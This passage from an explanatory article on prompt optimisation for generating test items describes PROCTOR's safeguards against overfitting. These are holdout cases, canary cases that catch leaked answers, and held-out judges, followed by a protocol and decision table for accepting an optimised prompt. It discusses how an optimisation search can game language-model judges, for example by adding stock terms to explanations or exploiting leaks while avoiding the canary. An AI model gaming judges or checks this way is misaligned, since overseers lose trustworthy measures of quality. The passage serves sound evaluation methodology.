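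PROCTOR also sets some cases aside before the search and never shows them to the models that propose or review edits. It reports only the overall pass rate on these cases. On the largest suite, the gains were 11.1 points on the cases used in the search and 10.5 on the held-out cases. This small difference is some evidence against sampling overfitting, but not against judge overfitting, because a model judge scored both groups in the same way. Most of the other holdouts had only four to eight cases, so a single case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

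The last safeguard is the canary, a case with a deliberately wrong expected answer. A system that actually does the task will fail it, so a perfect score triggers a check for leaked answers. In the later paper, Wahi cautions that passing a canary is a warning sign, not proof of cheating, since a bug could also cause it. A selective exploit might also avoid the canary. Canaries should stay out of the quality score, because otherwise the optimisation would reward wrong answers.

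These safeguards work better against leaks and broken prompts than against a biased judge. PROCTOR has no mechanical remedy for a judge that fails a sound explanation because of its wording, or one that ranks trivial faults above serious ones. When an agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal in one contract, the judge failed it for missing a stray semicolon. For judges that overrate tidy work, Wahi proposes capping the score when there is a serious defect, but hasn't measured the effect.

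An edit like the one that added stock terms to every explanation could pass both the mechanical checks and the holdout. The Teacher might reject it, but the Teacher is also a language-model judge. The Optimizer gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections, so an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only suit the Teacher better.

### Why a holdout wears out

A holdout loses its value if the developer keeps using it to make decisions, even if they see only the pass rate. Suppose 50 versions of a prompt all produce sound items 70% of the time, and the developer tests each version on 100 held-out passages. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 80% on average. A developer who picks that version has selected it for luck, so its score overstates its true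 rate of 70%.

Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that a holdout set can stay reliable through more uses if a program adds noise to the answers drawn from it and limits how much each one reveals. It is simpler for a developer to monitor the search with one set and leave another unopened until the end. Wahi recommends this too, because even a single overall score carries information about the set if it repeatedly affects which prompt is kept or when the search stops.

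Held-out judges and human raters also become less useful as checks when developers repeatedly use them to select prompts. A developer who keeps the prompts that a second judge scores highly after every round is optimising against both judges.

### A protocol for an optimised item set

Before the search, the developer should fix the following and leave them unchanged:

- the original item-writing prompt, as the baseline;
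- a set of passages for the final test, which neither the search nor the developer uses until the end;
- a held-out judge from another model family, with its own rubric;
- the rule-based tests, about 30 polished but empty controls, and the instructions for human raters;
- the share of sound items that the project needs, and the smallest improvement worth having.

After the search, the developer should use both prompts to generate items for the final passages. The rule-based tests and both judges then check every item, and the search judge also rates the controls and about 50 plain rewrites of optimised items. People rate a random sample of at least 100 items from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced them. A range of models or pupils also answer the items so that the developer can compare difficulty and discrimination.

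The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The search judge's gain disappears on the final passages | Reject the new prompt |
| The optimised items break more rules than the original ones | Reject, unless the rules prove to be wrong |
| The held-out judge finds no gain, or a decline | Reject, unless blind human ratings show a gain |
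| Plain rewrites lose more than half of the gain | Reject, unless people also prefer the original presentation |
| The judge passes more than 3 of the 30 empty controls | Ignore this judge's scores and decide on the other evidence |
| The margin of error for the human-rated gain includes zero | Keep the old prompt, or rate more items |
| The corrected pass rate is below the required share, even at the top of its margin | Reject the item set |
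| The new items separate strong and weak test takers less well | Reject for any test meant to rank them |

In the example with 1,000 items, a developer who needs at least 80% of the items to be sound should reject the set, because the corrected rate is only 79% even at the top of its margin. If the developer changes the prompt and tries again, the next test needs new passages and a new human sample.
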